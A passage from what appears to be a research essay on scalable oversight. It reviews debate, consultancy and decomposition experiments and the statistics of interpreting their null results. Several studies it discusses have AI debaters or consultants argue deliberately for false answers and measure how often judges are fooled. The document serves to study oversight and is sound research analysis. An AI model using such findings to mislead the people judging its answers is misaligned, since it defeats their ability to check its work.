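Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that one. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both agents completely.

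They tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their reported scores use a variant that equals twice the gap between the two probabilities. Converted back to probabilities, the scores mean that the judge gave the true answer about 81% on its own and 84 to 86% after a debate. With consultancy, the probability it gave to the consultant's answer was only 14 to 18 points higher when the consultant was truthful than when the consultant was lying.

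The objection is strongest when an experiment compares debate with consultancy. If two identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever of them is being scored, so the new measure in effect scores the judge's beliefs. A null result for debate against direct answering therefore still stands. But in both of Elasky and Nakasako's studies the consultants chose what to argue for, so the honesty of today's models raised the baseline's score. The follow-up had no deliberate liar, and the commenter who questioned macro-F1 said it looked more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate.

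The agent score difference also needs a manipulation check. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the measure relies on models simulating dishonesty reasonably well. If the models lie as clumsily as the consultants did in the NYU pilots, $p_{\text{false}}$ will be low and almost any method will look good.

### Crossing the judge with the critic

Testing one judge with one critic can't show which of them needs to improve. Changing only the judge can change the conclusion. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept the same AI advisers and compared debate with a collaborative protocol, in which the advisers try to settle their disagreement together. The weakest judge did about 6% better with the collaborative protocol, while two stronger judges did about 3 to 4% better with debate.

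Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* varied the two debaters separately instead. The researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and strengthened either side by favouring the samples that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the winning solutions more accurate, but strengthening the critic made no detectable difference. On some tasks accuracy was already near its ceiling, so a stronger critic could add little. The stronger critic was also better only at persuading the judge, whereas a critique written from the answer key is certain to be right.

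A two-by-two design pairs each of two judges, one ordinary and one better, with each of two critics, one ordinary and one perfect. The perfect critic gives a true objection to every wrong answer and agrees with every right one. The better judge might be the same model trained to run the critic's example through the program step by step, as long as it still can't solve the problems itself. Each judge also sees some answers without a critique, and its gain is the difference from that baseline. The gains below are invented.

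| Ordinary judge, ordinary critic | Ordinary judge, perfect critic | Better judge, ordinary critic | Better judge, perfect critic | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 18 | The critic was too weak |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 18 | The judge was too weak |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | Both were, and fixing one doesn't help |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The task left no room, the scoring is faulty or the idea fails here |

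All four rows begin with the same null result. In the third row, a team would see a gain only if it improved both its critic and its judge, and a team that improved only one would report another failure. The last row should worry supporters of debate if the answer key is sound and an expert can use the same critiques to reach the right verdict, because it would mean that even true objections can't help a judge of this kind. The first row is only partly reassuring, because it shows that a perfect critique would help but not that debaters who want to win would ever produce one.

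Running this design with the gpt-oss models would also test the explanation for their failure on code. In May, Elasky and colleagues said that both conditions must hold. Neither did, so they should expect the third row. Their June remark about rubber stamping suggests the first row instead, because a judge who follows the critic would benefit from a better critic without checking anything. A separate set of false objections would show how far to trust that gain.

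## When is a null result with human judges informative?

Researchers can buy more verdicts from a model judge, but they have to recruit, instruct and pay each human judge, so studies with human judges are often small. A small study can miss a useful method even if the debaters, the judges and the task pass every check.

### How many judgments does it take?

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on their own, and debate raises this to 70%. One group answers alone and another answers after a debate. Chance affects both scores, so researchers usually claim a difference only if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. A study's power is its probability of passing that test when the method does have an effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Each group then needs about this many independent judgments:

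$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two true accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 judgments per group, and detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed because the formula divides by the square of the gain.

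With 90 judgments per group, a study would detect the 10-point gain less than a third of the time. Its result can still be useful if the researchers report a confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Near 50% accuracy, the 95% interval extends $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/90}$, or about 15 points, on either side of the observed difference. So even if the two groups score the same, debate might still raise or lower accuracy by as much as 15 points.

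These numbers assume that every judgment comes from a different person. In practice, researchers often ask each judge several questions, and a careful reader will tend to do well on all of them. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes the same problem with animals from one farm, which resemble each other more than animals picked at random, so each adds less information. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

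$$DE = 1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

In a debate study, $m$ is the number of answers per judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same judge. With ten answers per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. This raises the required sample from 350 judgments per group to about 670, or 67 judges, and from 1,470 to about 2,790. Most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. *Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* gives the example of a trial in which surgeons insert about ten electrodes per patient. At a correlation of 0.2, the trial needs 90 electrodes per group instead of 32.

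Asking each judge more questions helps less and less. If answers from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, they never give more information than ten independent answers, no matter how many questions the judge answers. The problem is smaller if each judge tries both methods, because the judge's general ability then affects both scores equally.

Using too few questions can cause the same problem. If a hundred people read one debate in which the honest debater missed the main point, we learn a lot from their verdicts about that debate but very little about debate in general.

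### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

Lakens (2017) writes in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because their result wasn't significant. No sample can show that a difference is exactly zero, but researchers can choose the smallest effect worth caring about and test whether the data rule out effects that large or larger.

In *Making 'null effects' informative*, Harms and Lakens (2018) invent a trial of meditation for back pain with 664 patients. On a 100 mm pain scale, patients begin to feel "slightly better" at a difference of about 9 mm. Pain falls by 1.9 mm more with meditation than without, and the difference isn't significant. The researchers then use two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a difference of 9 mm or more in either direction. They do, so the researchers can act as if meditation makes no meaningful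 difference.

At the 5% level, these two tests are equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits. Showing only that debate doesn't help requires just one of the tests, which checks whether the top of that interval is below the smallest gain worth having. If debate adds nothing and judges are right 60% of the time, a study needs about 300 judgments per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point gain, and about 1,190 for a 5-point gain.

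Oversight research has no agreed threshold equivalent to the 9 mm. Researchers could set one based on how much of the judge's time a method takes. If a debate takes a judge ten minutes and answering directly takes two, debate should at least beat what the judge could do with eight more minutes. Researchers should choose the threshold before they see the data, or they will tend to pick one that suits the result.

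High power doesn't by itself make a null result informative. Researchers used to reason that if a study had a high chance of detecting a 10-point gain and found nothing significant, the true gain was probably smaller than 10. Harms and Lakens no longer recommend this. A study with 80% power to detect 10 points might observe a nonsignificant gain of 6, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 13, which includes 10. Elasky and colleagues reasoned from power about their two failed pairings, but this did little harm because the 95% intervals implied by their estimates end at about 4 and 3 points, close to the limits they gave.

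### Did consultancy fail, and did debate transfer?

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported 507 human judgments from five experiments. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific topics such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants instead questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned side.

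A third group took a transfer test. After the debate, they answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone who read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s was then asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight.

| Condition | Judges | Right before → after | Change in points, with 95% interval | Published p |
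| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | −2.5 (−17 to +12) | 1.0 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | +16.3 (+7 to +26) | .028 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | +7.9 (−4 to +20) | 1.0 |

The intervals are calculated from the published shares of judges who switched in each direction and, unlike the p-values, are not corrected for multiple tests. A team that runs many tests will get some significant results by luck, so Carro and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, capping each result at 1. In the debate condition, 19 judges switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it. The uncorrected p-value is about 0.003, so the result remained significant after a roughly tenfold correction.

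The transfer test's p-value is 1.0 because of the cap, not because the data perfectly match no effect. The test compared the judges' final accuracy with a coin toss. They got 52 of 89 right, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.14. The judges who answered the same question again got 53 of 92 right, which would not be significant on that test either (p is about 0.18). Their result was significant because Carro and colleagues compared it with the judges' own earlier answers, which happened to be worse than chance.

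Carro and colleagues say that the benefit of debate transfers, because the two debate groups ended within a point of each other. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the group with the related question could be 13 points worse, which would cancel most of the 16-point gain. The data are compatible with both full transfer and almost none.

The heading "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not" is also too strong, because consultancy may have added as much as 12 points. The fact that one result was significant and the other wasn't also doesn't show that debate beat consultancy. The difference between the two gains is about 19 points, with an uncorrected interval from 2 to 36.

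The evidence that debate helped is stronger than it appears in the table, although the gain was probably smaller. In two further conditions, 127 and 105 people read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points (p = .118) and 3.8 points (p = 1.0). Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10 points with an interval from about 5 to 16. Of the judges who started out wrong, 35% switched, compared with 16% of those who started out right, so they weren't just guessing again. With consultancy, 41% of those who started out wrong switched, compared with 44% of those who started out right. But when the debate conditions are pooled, debate's lead over consultancy shrinks to about 13 points, and the interval includes zero.

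Carro and colleagues planned their sample size to test whether a judge's initial belief changed how well the protocols worked, not to settle these comparisons. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people, or 40 per protocol, to detect a medium-sized effect. They had at least twice as many, but a comparison of two groups of 90 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 21 points.

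### More verdicts from model judges

The same paper has over 75,000 decisions by model judges, and those results are also mixed. Carro and colleagues told some models to hold a true or false belief about the topic before judging. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, both significant gains. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 52.3% to 50.8% over 396 verdicts, with an interval for the change of about −5 to +2 points. Unlike the consultancy result with people, Claude's result comes close to showing that debate didn't help.

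But that average combines two opposite changes. Claude's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with the false one. Carro and colleagues also point out that their instructions may have conflicted, because they told the judge both to answer from its assigned belief and to revise that belief if the debate gave it good reason. A judge that kept its belief may have been following the first instruction.

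Among smaller models with no assigned belief, accuracy depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the debater with the true statement came first and 42% when that debater came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Averaging over both orders makes debate look harmful, but a judge that favours whoever comes first isn't weighing the arguments. The title's claim about weaker AI models is therefore too general, because some of them did improve and some of the failures came from the judge rather than from debate.

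A significant result is also easier to get with models as judges. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) notes that any true difference between models becomes significant if researchers draw enough samples, and its researchers stopped sampling once their estimates were stable. A significant result therefore matters only if the effect is large enough to care about. More verdicts on the same hundred pairs of statements also can't show whether the result holds for other questions.

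Even large experiments with models can be too small once researchers divide them up. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much AI judges' verdicts depend on the wording of their prompts, and treated differences below 0.02 on its score as too small to matter. An earlier version, which tested three judges from one company, had reported no effect on the factuality task. When the researchers tested 24 judges, only four results on that task fell below the threshold, and they withdrew the claim. On another task, nine of the 24 results fell below it, but the researchers declined to call this a null result because 13 of the 24 were too imprecise to detect effects of the size reported. They also disclosed that they had set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

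### A precise null about weak advice

Modulo Research ran two experiments with human judges, and their null results differ a great deal in what they rule out. The main one, reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), gave 106 freelancers the same 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

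The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74% (p = 0.19). The published figures imply a 95% interval for the list's effect of about 3 points worse to 1 point better. Recchia and colleagues designed the study to detect an improvement of about 8 points, or four more correct answers out of 48. The interval rules out that gain and much smaller ones, so this null result is informative about the lists they used.

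The main analysis handled repeated judgments well by comparing 106 personal averages instead of treating 5,088 answers as independent. The difference between the two methods shows in the results for how far participants moved towards the right answer. Comparing personal averages gave p = 0.09, whereas a statistical model of all the answers gave p = 0.010 in favour of the group without the list. The model allowed for some people being better overall, but not for some people gaining more than others. This made its standard error about 0.06 instead of 0.09, which is probably why a doubtful difference looked convincing.

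Some of the study's precision came, unfortunately, from how little scores varied within each group. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, so anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%, and most participants ended up near that score. Ten other people who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%.

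Poor suggestions may explain why the lists didn't help. Experts who examined the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% for those it had marked as high priority. This is an implementation failure in the sense that better suggestions might have worked. The study also provides little evidence about catching errors, since all of that evidence came from these twelve questions.

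Online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, which is a worse sign for oversight. Several people explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and better suggestions might not fix it.

The group with the list did significantly worse in the first wave of participants (72% against 74%), but not in the second (75% against 74%). Between the waves, the researchers changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The bonus may have mattered, but the second wave had only 39 people, and the analysis by wave was exploratory.

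*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports an earlier experiment by the same researchers that came closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. This group was right 73% of the time (95% interval 69–77%), against 69% (65–73%) for the others. The preregistered test found no significant benefit, but the interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points. If the true gain was 4 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. Recchia and colleagues had chosen the sample size to compare assisted people with the model alone.

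The arguments did help when the model was wrong, which is when an oversight method most needs to help. That analysis was exploratory, so the result is worth testing in another experiment before relying on it.

The researchers write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They didn't test stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds.

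### Before saying that a protocol doesn't help

Suppose researchers decide in advance that a gain of less than 5 points over direct answering isn't worth having. Their conclusion then depends on the upper end of the 90% interval for the gain and on whether the method was actually carried out.

| Top of the 90% interval | Checks on the method | What the result supports | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
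| Above 5 points | Any | Nobody detected a benefit, but there may be one | Consultancy in Carro and colleagues; the one-round debate in Recchia and colleagues |
| Below 5 points | Failed or missing | This version doesn't help enough | GPT-4's lists of questions to research |
| Below 5 points | Passed | The protocol doesn't help judges like these enough on tasks like these | Neither study |

The interval has to account for repeated answers from the same judge and for the choice of questions. For debate, the earlier checks on the debater, the judge and the task apply. The same experiment should include a condition with perfect critiques, to test whether the same kind of judges can benefit from a good objection. If the whole interval lies between 0 and 5, the protocol helps, but too little to be worth using.

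With ten questions per judge and a correlation of 0.1, reaching the last row would take about 226 judges in each of the two main groups, plus the judges who see the perfect critiques. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for 20 minutes of research. At that rate, the two main groups would cost almost $80,000.

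## Did Ought's experiments count against decomposition?

Ought's tests of decomposition with human workers were much smaller than that. In the best known, the 2018 relay, volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours, which would have cost about $2,500 at the rate Recchia and colleagues paid. They solved four of 40 problems. The relay hardly tested decomposition, though critics have used its result as an argument against it. A 2020 experiment tested decomposition more directly but was too small to show whether splitting up an argument helped.

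### Ten minutes each

Ben Goldhaber led the relay, which ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A new player took over for another ten minutes, and the relay continued until someone found the correct answer or no more players came.

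The relay had 103 volunteers, and 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought's progress report for that half-year gives slightly different totals of 98 people and 281 turns, which is about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, and the researchers expected the relay to be substantially slower. So most chains probably ended before the relay had a reasonable chance to succeed.

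The longest chain did have enough time. Its 41 players spent almost seven hours on a program to count numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. They made good progress, but one line of the program recorded each number's first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished, probably because each player's ten minutes was too short to find it in such a large program. Another problem counted as unsolved because the answer after 13 turns was wrong by 0.00000001. Players solved a third problem in three turns, each building on the previous player's work.

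One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. Things went better when someone had left a specific job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which the next player could do without understanding the rest. Decomposition, in theory, requires this kind of subtask, but the rules didn't ask anyone to create one because Ought wanted to see what strategies people would invent without an enforced structure. A manipulation check would have counted how many turns ended with a self-contained task for the next player. Without that check, the relay mainly shows how hard it is to take over a stranger's unfinished work.

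Goldhaber's team thought the relay was probably less efficient than one person working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but they hadn't compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later commented that the experiment hadn't been very informative, because nobody could tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the difficulty. That comment doesn't identify a specific fault, so it gives little reason to discount the result. The better reason is that players spent so little time on most problems.

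Ought was also testing real decomposition with software called Mosaic, which enforced the structure that the relay left out. Seven to ten people took part in each of seven one-hour sessions, working mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In most sessions, they had about 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that took one person five to ten minutes would have taken the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few.

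In its progress report, Ought called both sets of experiments exploratory and "not aimed at providing substantial evidence for or against" decomposition. Ought published this caveat with the results, so it wasn't an excuse made up years later. Ought had also added participants it called oracles, who saw everything and directly answered the subquestions that were clearly answerable. This is a good diagnostic tool, similar to giving a judge perfect critiques. If a group still fails when an oracle answers all the easy subquestions, the difficulty must be in the remaining ones.

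### Judging a film review in pieces

In 2020 Ought tested whether people could judge an argument correctly if each of them saw only one step of it. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert, and the experiment worked like this:

1. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, even if it was false, and supported each subclaim with short quotations from the review.
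3. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined each step.
4. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some judged a subclaim from the quotations, while others judged the main claim on the assumption that its subclaims were true.
5. The researchers combined the estimates for each step and accepted the claim only if every step passed. This is the weakest-link rule, under which one bad step is enough to reject an argument.

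Each claim also had two simpler versions, one with no evidence and one with only quotations. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across all three versions and based its main analysis on 49 claims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| Version | What a judge saw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
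| No evidence | The claim | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Quotations only | The claim and quotations for and against it | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Full tree | One of about four steps | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

People couldn't guess the answers without evidence. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. With the full trees, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 true claims.

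These figures depend on two settings that Ought chose after seeing the data. One determined how to combine the judges' estimates for a step, and the other how high the combined estimate had to be. For the full trees, which had about 32 judgments each, the chosen settings let almost any judge reject the claim alone by giving a single estimate well below 23%. If Ought had instead required the median estimate for each step to exceed 75%, accuracy would have been 0.55. Ought published every judgment, so anyone could choose the settings using half of the claims and test them on the other half.

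The most important comparison is with the version that has only quotations, because it involves no decomposition: a single judge sees all the evidence at once. Full trees were 5 points more accurate, but with so few claims the 95% interval runs from roughly 14 points worse to 23 points better. Ought acknowledged that it hadn't shown a difference between the two versions. It also noted that some judges of full trees saw more text, which may have given them a small advantage. So the experiment shows that evidence helped people judge the claims, but not that dividing the evidence among judges helped.

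The result would have been easier to interpret if another group of judges had seen the whole tree. If they had also reached only 69%, the problem would have been the arguments. If they had reached 90%, most of the errors would have come from showing people one step at a time.

### Which errors could Ought have fixed?

Ought studied the errors at an intermediate setting, under which nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. Many of these errors had more than one cause.

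| Cause | Claims affected | Source of the problem | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges didn't notice that evidence was missing | 8 false claims | Rules and training | Let rebuttals make claims; train judges |
| A single step was too complex | 8 false claims | Small trees | Practice; simpler steps in larger trees |
| The evidence was too indirect | 6 true claims | Small trees | Larger trees |
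| The expert built the tree badly | 8 true claims | Materials | More checking |
| The claim wasn't clearly true or false | 5 true, 3 false | Materials | More checking |

One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. The second expert couldn't explain this because every rebuttal had to be a short quotation from the review. Ought could have fixed this problem by changing the rule.

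Indirect evidence poses a more fundamental difficulty. One reviewer praised a film by spending a paragraph describing the small humiliations its heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole is positive, but no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality, so a judge who sees only a few short quotations can't get the same impression.

Ought hadn't tried any of its remedies and said it couldn't be confident that they would work. In its lists, 14 of the 21 errors involved a step that was too complex or evidence that was too indirect. Larger trees were part of the remedy for both. So the fix for most of the errors assumed that more decomposition leads to better judgments, which the experiment had failed to demonstrate.

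Larger trees also make the weakest-link rule more demanding. The trees had about 4.2 steps each and recall was 0.42, so if the steps were independent, each step of a true argument passed about 81% of the time ($0.81^{4.2} \approx 0.42$). Ought hoped that trees with five levels would eventually work. At the same rate of branching, such a tree would have about 150 steps, and each would have to pass 99.4% of the time to keep the same recall. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but the error rate per step would have to fall from 19% to 0.6%.

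In Ought's *AMA*, an online question session in August 2022, its staff said that choosing the right task in these years had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. By then they were building Elicit, a research assistant based on the same idea.

### Wentworth against Shah

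Also in 2022, John Wentworth argued that the relay had failed as anyone familiar with companies should have expected. He warned that he was giving his raw intuitions, which were harsher than his considered view. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore it and solve the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought the published account was basically consistent with this, although it also describes players building on each other's work. If the participant was right, some of the four successes came from one person working alone rather than from decomposition.

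Wentworth recalls asking Paul Christiano in the summer of 2019 what the fallback plan would be when Ought's experiments inevitably failed. The relay had ended the previous November, so Wentworth either had a later experiment in mind or didn't know about its result.

Rohin Shah's Facebook forecast was about the relay. He expected one puzzle to take over 250 hours of work, more than 50 times as long as one person would need. That is about five times as much work as the relay spent on all 40 problems. But he thought a 45-minute problem was "much more doable", and many of the relay's problems were roughly that long. He was right that the relay would struggle, but he didn't predict that 36 of the 40 problems would go unsolved.

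Despite this forecast, Shah still expected decomposition to work for AI. A result that both men expected can't do much to settle their disagreement. Suppose the relay had a 10% chance of a clear success if decomposition works for AI and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.60 that decomposition works would move up to 0.88 after a success, but only down to 0.58 after a failure.

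Shah also said that Ought chose experiments whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would show that decomposition was hopeless. Such experiments are reasonable to try, as long as nobody later presents their failures as a fair test of decomposition. But with the numbers above, they fail 93% of the time, and researchers learn very little from each failure. A research programme made up only of such experiments could fail for years without giving its supporters a reason to stop.

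The defence also doesn't apply to all of Ought's experiments. Shah was thinking of goals such as getting people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. The film reviews were only about a page long, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims to suit two-level trees, so decomposition had a good chance of helping there if it works at all. If the chance of success was 50% with a sound idea and 10% with an unsound one, a clear failure would lower the same person's probability that the idea is sound from 0.60 to 0.45. The actual result wasn't clear enough to justify that large a drop.

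### Are companies a fair comparison?

Wentworth's stronger argument is that people have already tested decomposition many times in economic life. For example, a product designer who can also program gets better results than a designer working with a programmer, because the pair lose so much when explaining things to each other. An engineer in the discussion argued that ten people designing a product have to keep explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole, and that replacing them with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

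Shah replied that the staff of a company want different things, whereas copies of one AI model should have less reason to play politics. Wei Dai added that economists' explanations of inefficiency depend on people having conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had trouble coordinating. His reply is fair because copies of one person would have just as much to read in the ten-page document that nobody had time for.

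Another commenter pointed out that companies grow because dividing work is productive. Wentworth agreed that 100 people can get more done in a month than one person, but said the question is whether they can do so when nobody does a large piece. This also weakens the comparison with companies, because employees spend months learning how their piece fits into the whole, and companies rarely test what happens when nobody is allowed to. Companies show that sharing knowledge takes a lot of time, but not that small pieces can't work.

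Wentworth also argued that a single subproblem that can't be split could defeat the whole approach, since solving alignment this way requires splitting everything. He accepts that many problems can be split, as assembly lines show. His argument rules out decomposition only if at least one essential subproblem can't be split and is too hard for a single worker. Neither the relay nor the film reviews can show whether such a subproblem exists.

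Wentworth did accept one of Shah's points, that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, while an AI developer could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it in every copy of a model. He said that if the case for decomposition depends on this, testing it on people should be a high priority. A suitable experiment would give one team months to practise a procedure and then compare its members with equally experienced people working alone. Ought had also seen the need for practice, and wrote in 2018 that it wanted mostly permanent groups who could build up expertise. Most of the relay's players worked on only a few problems.

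### Does decomposition have to be learned?

Experiments with AI models support the complaint about inexperienced participants. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gave models long documents and let them pass parts of the work to copies of themselves. Without training, GPT-5.4 and two other models used the copies only sporadically. They sometimes read the whole document themselves, or gave a copy the original question without breaking it down. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better. The researchers concluded that decomposition had to be taught in their set-up, and they trained a model on examples of it.

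*Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for models that write code to split up their input. Including examples of good splits in the instructions greatly improved both the first split and the final result. The models often recovered from a bad first split, but the first split still affected overall performance. So untrained workers, whether people or models, are a poor test of decomposition. The relay can't show whether a practised team would have solved Ought's problems.

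### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success for decomposition since Ought's experiments. A small model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

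The researchers made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. The model saw the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returned one move and the new position. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, then kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and the required lead is $k$, the right answer beats a single rival with probability

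$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, a single run would contain about 1,000 errors. With a lead of three votes, the chance of an error falls to about one in a billion per move, and the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of having no errors. The actual run had none.

Ought's large trees seem to need voting, but voting works only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters don't all make the same mistake. In the activists example, the quotations made the false claim look more likely than not, so a hundred judges would have been even surer of the wrong answer than four.

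In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found the same problem in models. In their puzzle, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed its mistakes. One-step calls with voting had previously succeeded over a million uniform steps. Because of the few hard moves in this puzzle, they solved 76% of runs that needed 143 moves and only 16% of those that needed 168.

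To fix this, the researchers restored some of the context that decomposition had removed. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the researchers counted votes from these longer plans. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of runs that needed 195 moves. The hard moves differed between models, so a mixture of models might avoid some of the shared mistakes. Ought's 41 players had a similar difficulty, because each new player took over the same faulty line and had too little time to see how that line affected the final answer.

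### Do the newer experiments test the same idea?

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (following a plan) from insight (finding one). Their million-step run tested only execution, because the instructions already contained the strategy. The players in Ought's relay had to find a strategy as well.

| Experiment | Who split the task | What each worker saw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
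| Relay | The players, if they chose to | The whole problem, for ten minutes | 4 of 40 solved |
| Film reviews | An expert who had read the review | One step of the argument | 69% accuracy, with settings fitted afterwards |
| Towers of Hanoi | The researchers | The strategy, the last move and the position | 1,048,575 moves, no errors |
| Multiplication | The model | One part of the problem | All five-digit and 95% of six-digit problems solved |

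In the multiplication test, from an appendix to the Towers of Hanoi paper, copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split each problem and voted on them. This test is closer to Ought's question, but the model hardly needed any insight, because schools teach how to split up a multiplication.

An older test by EleutherAI suggests why the difference matters. When GPT-3 worked through nested sums in steps, its accuracy on the simplest ones rose from 15% to 66%. With three levels of nesting, it was still only 17%, because one wrong step usually made the final answer wrong. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored only 22% even with worked examples, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked examples still left out large conceptual leaps these problems required. Today's models are far better at such problems, but finding the right steps is still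 a different skill from carrying them out.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, ran the kind of comparison that was missing from the film-review experiment. In one condition, a model did a whole task in a single context. In another, it followed a list of subtasks but still saw everything. In the last, separate workers did the same subtasks and passed each other short messages. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of limiting what each worker can see. Yu and colleagues express this effect as

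$$G = H(M\mid m) - \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $M$ is everything one worker has accumulated and $m$ is the message it passes on. $H(M\mid m)$ is the amount of information the message leaves out, and leaving information out helps by removing clutter. $\Delta$ is the part of the omitted information that the next worker needed, and $\beta$ is larger for more capable models. Across 18 comparisons, separate workers did better when the messages contained nearly everything the next worker needed. The benefit shrank or reversed when the messages left out something important, especially for more capable models.

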